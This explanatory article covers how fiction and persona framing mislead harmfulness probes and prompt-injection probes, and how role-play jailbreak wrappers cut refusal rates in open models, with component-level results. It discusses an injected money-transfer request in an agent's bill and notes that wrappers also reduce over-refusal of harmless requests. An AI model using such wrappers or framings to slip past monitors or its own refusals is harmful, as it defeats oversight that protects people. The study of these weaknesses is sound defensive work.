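# How fiction and role-play framing mislead harmfulness probes in language models

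## What does a harmfulness probe measure, and what are the two errors?

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score how harmful a request or reply is. Developers run these probes alongside chat assistants to catch people who want help with cyberattacks, weapons and similar misuse. The scores are harder to trust when people use the assistants to write fiction or talk with invented characters. The probe may give a low score to a request for real harmful help because it comes inside a story, or a high score to a harmless story because its theme is dark.

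### From tokens to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called the residual stream. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer computes something from it and from the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. A token's activations at a layer are the numbers the model computes for it there. They form a vector, or a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

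A linear probe turns such a point into a single number:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) took h from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They passed the score through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and compared the result with the threshold.

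A probe scores each token in a request, so it has to combine many scores into one. The simplest method is to average them, but this can hide a small harmful portion of a long request. Suppose 50 tokens in a request of 1,000 score +4 and the other 950 score −1. The average is −0.75, so a probe with a threshold of zero would not flag the request. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that avoids this dilution by relying on the highest-scoring tokens. If a probe takes the maximum score, however, one odd token can cause it to flag a harmless request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes averaging scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens during training, so that content counts as harmful only if the scores stay high for a stretch. Both problems can arise in fiction, since pages of narrative may contain only a few lines of dangerous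 detail, and an innocent scene may include a lurid word.

A probe's measurement also depends on whose tokens it scores. Prompt-side measurements use the tokens of the request, and response-side measurements use those of the model's reply. Kramár and colleagues studied only the prompt side. Cunningham and colleagues scored every token in both the request and the reply, but their training labels applied to the exchange as a whole.

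A probe's weights are learned from labelled examples, so a high score means only that the new activations resemble those of the examples labelled harmful. Kramár and colleagues used requests for help with cyberattacks as their harmful examples, while Cunningham and colleagues built their system around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There is no reason to expect either probe to work in the other's domain, and neither measures harmfulness in general.

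Developers accept this indirectness because probes cost almost nothing to run. The obvious alternative, having another language model check every exchange, can double the cost of the service if the checker is as capable as the model it checks. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of prompted Gemini classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini.

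### Directions and confounds

Kramár and colleagues trained w, adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. A simpler method, common in research on the internals of models, needs no training. The researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, records the activations at the same layer and token position each time, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a difference-of-means direction, which researchers call the harmfulness direction when the two sets differ in harmfulness.

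Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The two harmful requests have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2), and the two harmless ones have (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is w = (4, 1). To put the boundary halfway between them, at (3, 1.5), we set b = −13.5, because w·(3, 1.5) = 13.5. The probe then classifies a new request with activation (4, 2) as harmful, because it scores 16 + 2 − 13.5 = 4.5, and one with activation (2, 3) as harmless, because it scores 8 + 3 − 13.5 = −2.5. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the procedure is the same.

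The same subtraction gives a refusal direction when the two sets are requests the model refuses and requests it accepts. This direction may differ from the harmfulness direction, because a model can refuse a harmless request or accept a harmful one.

The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to harm. Suppose the harmful set consists of blunt one-line questions, while 30% of the harmless set consists of requests for stories. If fiction shifts the activations by a vector f on average, the harmless mean includes 0.3f, so the difference of means includes −0.3f along with whatever it has picked up about harm. Storytelling is a confound in this data, meaning a feature that varies with the label but isn't what the label is supposed to capture. A trained probe can also pick up the confound, because relying on it lowers the training penalty.

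If researchers draw the test examples from the same pool as the training examples, any confound is present in both, and a probe that relies on it still looks accurate. Kramár and colleagues guarded against this by making every test set differ in distribution from the training data. They also included "hard negatives", harmless requests that look much like harmful ones. These are plentiful in cybersecurity, since defenders and attackers often ask about the same weakness in the same words. Crime novels, war stories and horror provide hard negatives in fiction.

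### Two kinds of framing

Framing is how a user presents a request. With fictional framing, the user asks for content as part of an invented story or scene. With persona framing, the user asks the model to speak or act as an assigned character. Researchers often create either kind with a wrapper, which is fixed text they place around many different requests so that only the framing of each request changes.

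Writing a story about a smuggler and speaking as one are different tasks, though people call both role-play. As the story's author, the model narrates, decides what the smuggler says, and can end the scene before he explains how he gets past customs. Under a persona, the model replies as the smuggler, so "I" refers to him, the user's next question is addressed to him, and there is no narrator who can cut away. Many requests mix the two. In text adventure games, for instance, the model narrates the world and voices everyone in it.

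Neither framing is suspicious in itself. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, allows businesses to give Claude another name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp", but they may not use the persona to make Claude abandon its principles. Anthropic also distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views. Lines spoken in a role are performative, so the model isn't lying when its character makes a false claim about his childhood. Anthropic treats harm separately, and the character's accurate account of how to make a poison can still be harmful.

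### The four cases

The goal of a request is what the requested text would help someone do, regardless of how the request is framed. Goal and framing can vary independently, which gives four cases.

| | Plain request | Framed request |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful goal** | A user asks outright for working instructions for a weapon. The score should be high. | A user asks for a scene in which a character gives the same working instructions. The score should be high. A low score is a **miss**. |
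| **Harmless goal** | A user asks for the history of a war. The score should be low. | A user asks for a chapter about a massacre in that war, with no usable method in it. The score should be low. A high score is a **false alarm**. |

Statisticians call the miss a false negative and the false alarm a false positive. Probes make both errors on plain requests too. For example, a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting tricks to look out for may well cause a false alarm. Attributing an error to framing therefore requires comparing the framed request with a plain one that has the same goal. This is straightforward for misses, because a harmful request that the probe catches can be put in a story or role-play to see whether its score falls below the threshold. False alarms are harder to attribute. A request for a chapter about a massacre differs from most plain harmless requests in subject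 as well as form, so a high score could come from the violence, the fictional framing or both. The fair comparison is a plain factual question about the same massacre.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on how rare real misuse is. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose their thresholds to minimize a weighted sum of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. A probe set up this way will let some borderline harmful requests pass, and any framing that lowers the score slightly will let more pass.

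Kramár and colleagues track nine error rates, including those for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), multi-turn attacks and random long-context traffic. None of the nine is specific to fiction. Any false alarm on a harmless story would be counted only as part of a broader average, so their probe could have a low overall false-alarm rate and still often flag harmless fiction.

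### What counts as harmful in a story

To count misses and false alarms, someone has to decide which stories are harmful. Fiction can be harmful in two quite different ways.

Some text is harmful because of what a reader could do with it. A synthesis route with quantities and temperatures works just as well when a fictional chemist recites it to his apprentice. Other text is harmful because of what it depicts, whether or not anyone could use it. Sexual content involving children, including in fiction, is the clearest example. Much dark fiction is harmful in neither way. For example, a murder described from the killer's point of view may be unpleasant to read without teaching anyone how to kill.

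This suggests a rule for labelling. A passage is harmful if, taken out of its story, it would give someone usable help with real harm. These cases belong in the top row of the table. A passage that would not give such help is still harmful if the applicable policy forbids the depiction itself, but it needs a separate label because removing the framing would also remove the content. All other passages are harmless, even if they are grim.

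The two published policies mostly fit this rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could hurt people. The only contextual exception is limited work on text the user has supplied, such as translating it or correcting its grammar. For example, the model may give a general overview of methamphetamine and its dangers, but not a recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations. Because the limit depends on the level of detail, a novelist can write about a drug cook as long as the page is no use as a manual. OpenAI also treats disguised disallowed content, such as text written backwards or in cipher, as equal to the content itself. It does not list fiction among the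 disguises, but the same reasoning applies to it.

Context sometimes affects whether a depiction is allowed. OpenAI prohibits sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real", but it permits erotica and extreme gore in scientific, historical, news, artistic and other appropriate contexts. Asking for a story is apparently not enough to count as an artistic context. In one worked example, a user wants a steamy story about two people on a train, and the approved reply tells the story but leaves out the explicit part. OpenAI was exploring at the time how to permit more erotica and gore for adults, so the correct label for such a story can depend on the product and the year.

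OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later revision, dated August 18, 2026. The listed changes concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own capabilities. None mentions fiction, though the notes also refer to small edits without itemizing them.

Anthropic relies less on rules and more on judgment. Claude must not give real help towards mass-casualty weapons, even when the person asking probably has a legitimate reason, such as writing a novel. For less dangerous requests, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the value of creative work, including work on themes such as torture and sexual abuse, against the chance that someone is "using it as a shield". Claude should also consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether the information is freely available. Anthropic also considers it a mistake for Claude to refuse clearly hypothetical scenarios or fiction, or to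 judge a request harmful because of its superficial features. A probe makes the latter mistake when it gives a story a high harmfulness score because of its vocabulary.

A fixed rule is easier to work with when building a probe, because two annotators who apply the methamphetamine rule to the same page will usually agree. If they have to weigh artistic value against possible misuse instead, they may disagree even when both are careful, and the probe then learns from inconsistent labels.

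The labelling rule is based only on the text, but developers want the user's purpose to count as well for some requests. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter. The model should answer if that is all the user asks, but refuse if the user wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives. The number is the same in both cases, but helping in the second would implicitly endorse the plan. So a probe that ignored everything around the requested content would be wrong about some plain requests. A detector should take a stated harmful purpose into account, but still flag usable instructions when the stated purpose is fiction.

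Prompt-side labels are also difficult to assign because a prompt may not determine how harmful the reply will be. A user might ask for a scene in which a chemist shows an apprentice his work, without saying how much chemistry to include. One reply might describe stained hands and a bad smell, and another might amount to a protocol. A prompt-side probe has to score the request before either reply exists.

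Reasonable people will disagree about fictional propaganda even after reading the full text. Suppose a novelist asks for the speech with which an extremist leader wins over a crowd, and wants it to be persuasive because the chapter won't work otherwise. OpenAI forbids content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence. It allows critical or factual discussion in contexts like news reporting, historical analysis and education, but doesn't list fiction among them. In its worked example, a recruitment pamphlet is forbidden even with a disclaimer. Anthropic specifically mentions fictional propaganda, says that a creative project can legitimately require it but that it could also do harm, and leaves the decision to Claude's judgment. On a plain reading, the speech is more likely to be refused under OpenAI's policy than under Anthropic's.

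Considering the speech outside the novel helps with labeling the extreme cases. A speech for a real movement, built on real grievances, could recruit people just as well on a leaflet, while one for an invented cause on an invented planet could do little harm. Most requests fall somewhere between, and a test set that assigns each one to a single row of the table will count some reasonable disagreement about labels as probe error. It is better to group these in-between cases and report their scores separately.

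## How can framing produce both misses and false alarms?

A story can pull a probe's score in two directions at once. The fictional frame may lower the score, while the dark vocabulary that often comes with fiction raises it. A simple formula helps in working out when each error occurs:

s = b0 + bH·H + bF·F + bD·D + bHF·H·F

H is 1 if the request's goal is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. F is 1 for a fictional frame and 0 for a plain request. D measures how dark the wording is, with 0 for neutral language, 1 for a typical blunt harmful request, and higher values for lurid prose. A plain, harmless, neutrally worded request scores b0. A harmful goal adds bH points, a frame adds bF, and each unit of darkness adds bD. The last term applies only when a harmful goal comes inside a frame, so framing can affect harmful requests differently from harmless ones.

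Each coefficient depends on both the model and the probe. If a fictional frame adds a vector f to the activations on average, it adds w·f on average to the score of a linear probe with weights w, so bF = w·f. The formula is only approximate for a probe that uses its highest token scores, and real requests differ in far more than three ways.

### A worked example

Take these invented numbers: b0 = −4, bH = 2, bF = −1, bD = 4, bHF = 0, and a threshold of 0.

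| Request | H | F | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 + 2 + 4 = **+2** |
| Quietly worded harmful request in a story | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 + 2 − 1 + 2 = **−1** |
| Lurid harmless story | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −4 − 1 + 6 = **+1** |

The probe catches the plain request, misses the quiet one and flags the harmless story. No threshold corrects both errors, because it would have to be below −1 to catch the quiet request and at least +1 to let the story pass. With a threshold between those values, the probe makes both errors.

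The frame is only partly responsible. The quiet request scores three points less than the plain one, but two of those points come from its milder wording. The story's false alarm comes from its lurid wording. A plain factual question in equally lurid words would score +2, so the frame lowered the story's score. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) similarly observes that jailbreak detectors over-flag harmless prompts containing alarming terms.

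More generally, a harmless story outscores a harmful one whenever bD times the difference in darkness exceeds bH + bHF. In the example, half a unit of darkness is enough to cancel out the effect of the harmful goal. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes on matched harmful and harmless requests, reports a related problem in which harmful requests can score above their harmless partners while scores overlap across pairs. A probe can therefore rank every pair correctly even though no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

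Now suppose two requests have the same frame and the same darkness, and differ only in their goals. Every term cancels except two:

harmful score − harmless score = bH + bHF

For the probe to make both errors, the harmful request must score at or below the threshold and the harmless one above it. The harmful request then scores lower than the harmless one, which requires bHF to be negative and larger in size than bH. Framing would have to reverse the harm signal, so that a harmful goal lowers the score within a story.

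### Shift, shrinkage and reversal

Framing can therefore affect scores in three ways that need different remedies. The next table shows them with more invented numbers. The first three coefficients that don't involve framing stay the same as before, and darkness is 0.75 throughout, so a plain harmful request scores +1 and a plain harmless one scores −1.

| Effect of framing | bF | bHF | Framed harmful | Framed harmless | Gap |
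|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Common shift | −2 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Shrinking gap | +0.75 | −1.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Reversal | +1.5 | −3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

A common shift changes the probe's scores for all framed requests by the same amount. A downward shift causes misses but makes false alarms on stories rarer, and an upward shift does the opposite. Harmful framed requests still score higher than harmless ones, so a separate threshold for framed requests would correct for the shift if the service could recognize the frame.

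When the gap shrinks, no threshold can restore the lost separation. The probe in the table still classifies both framed requests correctly, but a difference in darkness of 0.125, down from 0.5, would now cancel out the harmful goal's effect on the score. Ordinary variation between stories would therefore produce both misses and false alarms.

With a reversal, the probe ranks framed requests backwards. A lower threshold would flag the harmless request before it caught the harmful one.

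Some truthfulness probes do reverse. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer factual questions as the ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored published lie-detection probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer ranks as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards. Many probes did well when the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the characters. But in that comparison, a probe could separate true answers from false ones by the system prompt alone (the instructions placed before the conversation). When the researchers placed both answers under the same character's prompt, one probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.901 to 0.328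 and another from 0.862 to 0.438.

The likely cause is that the probes had partly learned to detect obedience. An ordinary assistant follows its instructions by telling the truth, while a model playing a flat-earther follows them by saying something false. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. It reached 0.976 under the shared character prompt, compared with 0.885 for a similar probe trained without those questions. This is only indirect evidence about harmfulness probes, because it doesn't measure how much of the harm signal survives framing.

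### How the training data decides what a frame means

In the earlier example of a confound, 30% of the harmless training examples were stories and none of the harmful ones were, so the difference of means contained −0.3f. In general, if a share pH of the harmful examples and a share pN of the harmless ones have a frame, the difference of means contains (pH − pN)·f. A frame adds w·f to the score, so the training mix contributes

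(pH − pN)·|f|²

to bF. The squared length |f|² is always positive, so the sign depends only on which set contains more framed examples. The rest of bF depends on how far the frame overlaps with the other features that separate the two sets, which the mix of frames alone doesn't determine.

Suppose a developer trains a probe on blunt harmful questions and a broad sample of ordinary traffic, in which 10% of requests are for fiction. The probe then treats the fictional frame as evidence of safety and misses harmful requests in stories. To fix this, the developer adds role-play jailbreaks until they make up 60% of the harmful set, but leaves the harmless set unchanged. If the two sets are the same size, six out of every seven framed examples are now harmful. The frame's contribution to bF changes from −0.1|f|² to +0.5|f|², and the probe starts to flag harmless requests for fiction. There is no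 such exact formula for a probe trained by gradual weight adjustment, but training pushes it in the same direction.

Equal shares would remove this term, but they may not be enough. If the framed harmful examples are all jailbreak templates and the framed harmless ones are all bedtime stories, the probe can still separate them by the style of the frame. Putting harmful and harmless requests inside the same frames is safer.

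Harmful and harmless examples also need matched wording. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, checked 14 public safety datasets with a classifier that uses which words a text contains but not their order. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, so training on these datasets strongly favors probes that rely on vocabulary. They then had Claude write more than 500,000 pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless twin that kept as many of the same words as possible. The writing sessions received a running tally of which words were becoming unevenly distributed between the two sides. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the harmless twin by 13,896. Later editing roughly halved that imbalance.

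### Harmless look-alikes in prompt-injection probes

The effect of matched training examples is easier to see in a related task, detecting indirect prompt injections. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools on someone's behalf, reads emails, files and web pages written by other people. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material, hoping the agent will follow them. Developers can screen the material with a linear probe. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied such probes on six open models of roughly 8 to 31 billion parameters, using simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

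The usual training data consists of moments just after an agent reads an injection and other moments from the same attacked runs. The two kinds of moment also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier with no access to the model, using only seven numbers that describe position and length, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications included in its training data.

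Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared attacks with harmless cases at the same moment. In one banking task, the agent opens a bill containing a formatted message, supposedly from the user, with a request to transfer money to the attacker's account. The "clean twin" is the same bill without the message. The "look-alike" keeps the formatting and the signature, but its message is only a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday. Another case keeps the transfer request but removes the formatting. The formatting corresponds to F and the attacker's request to H.

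At a threshold of 0.5, probes trained the usual way flagged a median of 98% of look-alikes and 80% of clean twins across the six models. They still ranked attacks above clean twins fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.87. A harmless text could exceed the threshold because of its formatting or its place in the conversation.

The researchers then added clean runs, look-alikes and unformatted attacks to the training data. To isolate the effect of the data, they trained the same type of classifier with and without these additions:

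| Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 (median of six models) | Usual data | With additions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% |
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% |
| Unformatted attacks (should be flagged) | 97% | 96% |

Each kind of added example reduced false alarms most on its own kind. Adding only clean twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%. Adding only look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% and on twins from 57% to 37%. When the clean twins were replaced with an equal number of clean moments from elsewhere in the conversations, 45% of twins were still flagged, compared with 22%.

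The improvement carried over only partly. In applications missing from the training data, the retrained classifier flagged few harmless cases, but it caught only 58% of unformatted attacks, down from 89% before the additions. Its ranking of those attacks against clean twins improved slightly, from 0.82 to 0.85, while scores fell overall, so the extra misses seem to come from a shift shared across the scores. The classifier also flagged 49% of harmless look-alikes in two attack formats for which it had seen no harmless examples in training. By analogy, a harmfulness probe trained on harmless bedtime stories might still flag harmless dialogue with a pirate.

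The false alarm rate also depends on the threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of normal material from the training applications, the classifier trained on the usual data flagged 44% of look-alikes instead of 95%, and the retrained one flagged 2%. A strict threshold can prevent many of the false alarms a shortcut causes, but the probe still uses the shortcut. None of these tests involved fiction, so the results can't be used to predict how often a harmfulness probe will flag a story, but they show that changing only the training examples can remove most false alarms of this kind.

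### A test that separates the effects

A crossed test uses matched requests to cover all four combinations of goal (harmful or harmless) and framing (plain or wrapped in fiction or role-play). For each harmful request, the tester writes a harmless one on the same subject in equally dark language, then presents both plainly and inside the same set of framings. Writing each pair in a quiet and a lurid version gives eight combinations and shows how much of any error comes from the wording.

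Unusually, *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes harmless goals in elaborate frames. For example, it presents a request for advice on protecting one's own work from piracy once as research for a film script and again as a forum post for a documentary drama.

The tester should choose one threshold in advance, such as one that flags 1% of ordinary traffic, and use it in every cell. Tuning the threshold separately for framed requests would hide any score shift common to harmful and harmless requests, which would still affect users of the real service. The tester should report the number and rate of misses in each harmful cell and of false alarms in each harmless cell.

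Suppose the probe misses 10% of plain harmful requests and flags 2% of plain harmless ones. If framing changes these rates to 40% and 0.2%, the scores have probably shifted down. If it changes them to 40% and 15%, the gap between harmful and harmless scores has probably shrunk or reversed. However, both rates could also rise because different wrappers move the scores by different amounts.

Average scores and pairwise comparisons help settle such cases. At equal darkness, bF is the average change in the scores of harmless requests when they are framed. The gap between harmful and harmless averages is bH for plain requests and bH + bHF for framed ones. Comparing harmful and harmless twins inside the same wrapper also cancels any shift the wrapper causes in both. The gap has shrunk if the harmful twin still scores higher on average but by less than in plain form, and the signal has reversed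 if the harmful twin scores lower on average.

Some existing tests cover only half of this design. *CT0* (2026) reports results on a split of the WildJailbreak dataset with 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all written in the style of jailbreaks. At a threshold of 0.3, its fast screening stage caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised these figures to 95.5% and 16.2%. Without plain versions of the same requests, we can't tell how much the style contributed to either kind of error. With only 210 harmless requests, each false alarm also changes the rate by about half a percentage point.

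Wu and Wei placed harmful requests and their harmless counterparts inside the same wrappers, drawn from 257 public jailbreak templates, many of them role-play personas, and four encodings that disguise the words. For a model with one billion parameters, their fitted curves give a probe error (1 minus AUROC) of 0.054 on plain pairs and 0.172 on wrapped ones. Harmful and harmless requests are therefore harder to separate inside the wrappers, though the encodings account for part of the difference. But they trained a separate probe for each condition, on models without chat training, and AUROC within the wrapped set would not change if the wrappers shifted all scores equally. To test for such a shift, one could train a probe only on the plain pairs and run it on both sets at one threshold. The probe would have to score only the tokens of the request, because every wrapped example also ends with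 a refusal.

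## How do role-play jailbreaks turn a refusal into compliance?

A role-play jailbreak tries to make a model comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse by placing the request inside a part to play, often without rewording it. If this works, refusal training no longer stops the request, and the probe has to catch it. The probe's misses matter most in this case, because a missed request does little damage if the model refuses it. Refusal and the probe both depend on the same model's activations, so a framing that weakens refusal may also lower the probe's score.

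### The parts of a wrapper

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) divides a role-play wrapper into three parts. The persona comes before the request and gives the model an identity and an assignment. The scenario surrounds the request and presents it as an event in an invented situation. The closing instructions set the task, the rules for answering and the form of the answer. These instructions describe a complete reply, and a refusal doesn't fit that description.

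The study's four wrappers are set in an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. They use professional roles rather than stories, so the results tell us more about persona framing than about fiction. A novelist's request has a scenario, but it doesn't have to give the model an identity or end with rules about a report.

### Two explanations from 2023

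*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of jailbreaks, and later work still starts from them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean dropping a role or ignoring an instruction. If the instructions influence the model strongly enough, it complies.

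The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns to read far more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand and answer an unusual request without applying the refusal it learned on ordinary ones. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) lists ciphers, less widely spoken languages, pictures made of typed characters and scientific jargon among the disguises that have exploited this gap.

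Training models to refuse harmful requests in more styles should help with mismatched generalization. It may help less with competing objectives, because a user can keep adding instructions that favor compliance.

Role-play fits the first explanation well, since the request is often stated openly and the text around it consists mostly of instructions. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) offers some evidence that safety training can also override the role. In its tests, models played villains less faithfully than benevolent characters and had most trouble with deceit, manipulation and selfishness, which the study attributes to a conflict with safety training. But mismatched generalization could also apply, because a plainly worded request inside a long military briefing may be unlike anything in the refusal training, even though every word is familiar.

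Neither explanation identifies which parts of a prompt or which computations inside the model change the outcome. More recent experiments address both questions.

### Adding the parts one at a time

Chowdhury and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public test sets. For each request they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output, then placed both requests in the same wrappers.

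Without a wrapper, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. With a wrapper, the refusal rate averaged across the four wrappers was between 0% and 10.4%. Qwen3 refused no requests under any wrapper. The other three models refused most often under the historical case study, where they refused 13% to 21% of requests.

This comparison is flawed for the Llama and Qwen models because their plain requests came with a short system message calling the model a helpful assistant, but their wrapped requests did not. Removing that message could explain part of the fall in refusals. Gemma's chat template doesn't accept system messages, so Gemma had none in either condition, and its refusal rate still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench.

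Gemma's low starting refusal rates are doubtful because they come from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. In a second experiment, where language models judged the replies, Gemma refused 98.8% of plain AdvBench requests. The two experiments used separately generated replies and different numbers of requests, so the labelling method may not explain the whole difference.

This second experiment also handled system messages the same way throughout. It used 257 AdvBench pairs and 200 HarmBench pairs, and it tested all eight combinations of the wrapper's parts. The judges counted a reply as harmful help if it gave concrete assistance towards a harmful goal, even partial assistance or assistance after a disclaimer. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

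| Parts around the harmful request | Refusal | Harmful help | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 10.5% |
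| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 15.4% |

No single part of the jailbreak raises harmful help much on its own. The scenario alone raises it by about 5 points and the closing instructions alone by about 13. Together they produce harmful help in 65.8% of cases, compared with the roughly 32% expected if their separate effects added up. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raises harmful help by 38.4 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raises it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raises it by a further 12.4 points.

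This surplus could arise even if the parts don't interact inside the model. If a model refuses whenever some internal quantity exceeds a threshold, two small reductions may each leave it above the threshold but together take it below. Either way, someone who tested only a persona would conclude that role-play hardly matters, since harmful help rises by less than 4 points. A probe's scores might behave similarly, so a probe test should include whole wrappers as well as their parts.

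The table also shows that the refusal rate is a poor measure of harm. Combining a persona with a scenario leaves almost the same refusal rate as combining a scenario with closing instructions, but the share of replies that give harmful help is 15 points higher with the second pair. With the first pair, the model more often neither refused nor gave usable help.

The judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 labels in the four-model experiment as uncertain, including 8,001 that they had counted as harmful help. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far each effect could move if every uncertain label, and every label in the "neither" category, changed in the least favorable way. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions would still have an effect of at least 9.9 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario would have an effect of at least 17.9. The persona's effect could be anywhere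 from −26.5 to +46.3 points. The errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, but the persona's estimated effect of 12.4 points is less certain than the other two effects.

### Harmless requests in the same wrappers

The wrappers also reduced refusals of harmless requests. Gemma refused 18.1% of the harmless counterparts to AdvBench without a wrapper, but at most 0.8% with any of the wrappers. A role-play frame can reduce a model's overcaution while also removing warranted refusals.

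In a later set of runs, Chowdhury and colleagues gave all four models harmless counterparts of AdvBench requests, with the scenario and closing instructions from the military and security-exercise wrappers. The judges labelled 32% to 43% of the replies as harmful help, depending on the model, and 20% to 33% when the persona was added. One plausible reason is that the closing instructions call for operational detail about an adversary, which a model can supply even when the request itself is harmless. But we can't tell from the counts alone which replies were harmful and which were ambiguous defensive advice or judging mistakes. Nobody independently checked that the counterparts were harmless, and at least one was still a harmful request.

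A wrapper that itself asks for attack procedures complicates the crossed test of goal and framing. Even if the request placed inside it is harmless, the goal of the whole prompt is not, so a high score isn't necessarily a false alarm. If the model supplies the procedures, a response-side probe is right to score the reply as harmful. The tester therefore has to label the complete prompt and the actual reply.

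### Which computations in Llama carry the effect?

Each layer of these models has attention heads, which work in parallel to bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms each token's activations separately. Chowdhury and colleagues had found that editing the activations at the assistant-start tokens could restore refusal, so they looked there for the heads and MLPs responsible. They did this search only on Llama-3.1-8B, using AdvBench requests and the security-exercise wrapper.

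To study the scenario's effect, the researchers ran a request with only the closing instructions and recorded the outputs of certain attention heads at the assistant-start tokens. They then added the scenario and ran the request again, replacing those heads' outputs with the recorded ones. If the model then gives less harmful help, those heads had been carrying some of the scenario's influence on the reply. The researchers also did the reverse, inserting outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it. They tested the closing instructions the same way, and none of the runs included a persona.

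After choosing the most influential components on a small set of requests, they fixed the choice and tested it on 258 others:

| Component (layers counted from 0 to 31) | Part of the wrapper | Harmful help when its effect is removed | Harmful help when its effect is inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in layer 15 | Scenario | −56.2 points | +20.5 points |
| MLP in layer 10 | Closing instructions | −33.3 points | +10.9 points |
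| Three heads in layer 12 | Closing instructions | −29.5 points | +1.2 points |

The choice of heads matters, because replacing two random groups of three heads in layer 15 produced no such reduction. A third random group happened to include one of the selected heads, and replacing that group lowered harmful help by 37.2 points.

The heads and the MLP influence refusal, but inserting their outputs has much less effect than removing them, so most of the change from refusal to compliance needs something else in the prompt or the model. For the persona, the researchers found no component of comparable importance in this direction. Substituting the MLP output they had selected in layer 15 left refusal unchanged.

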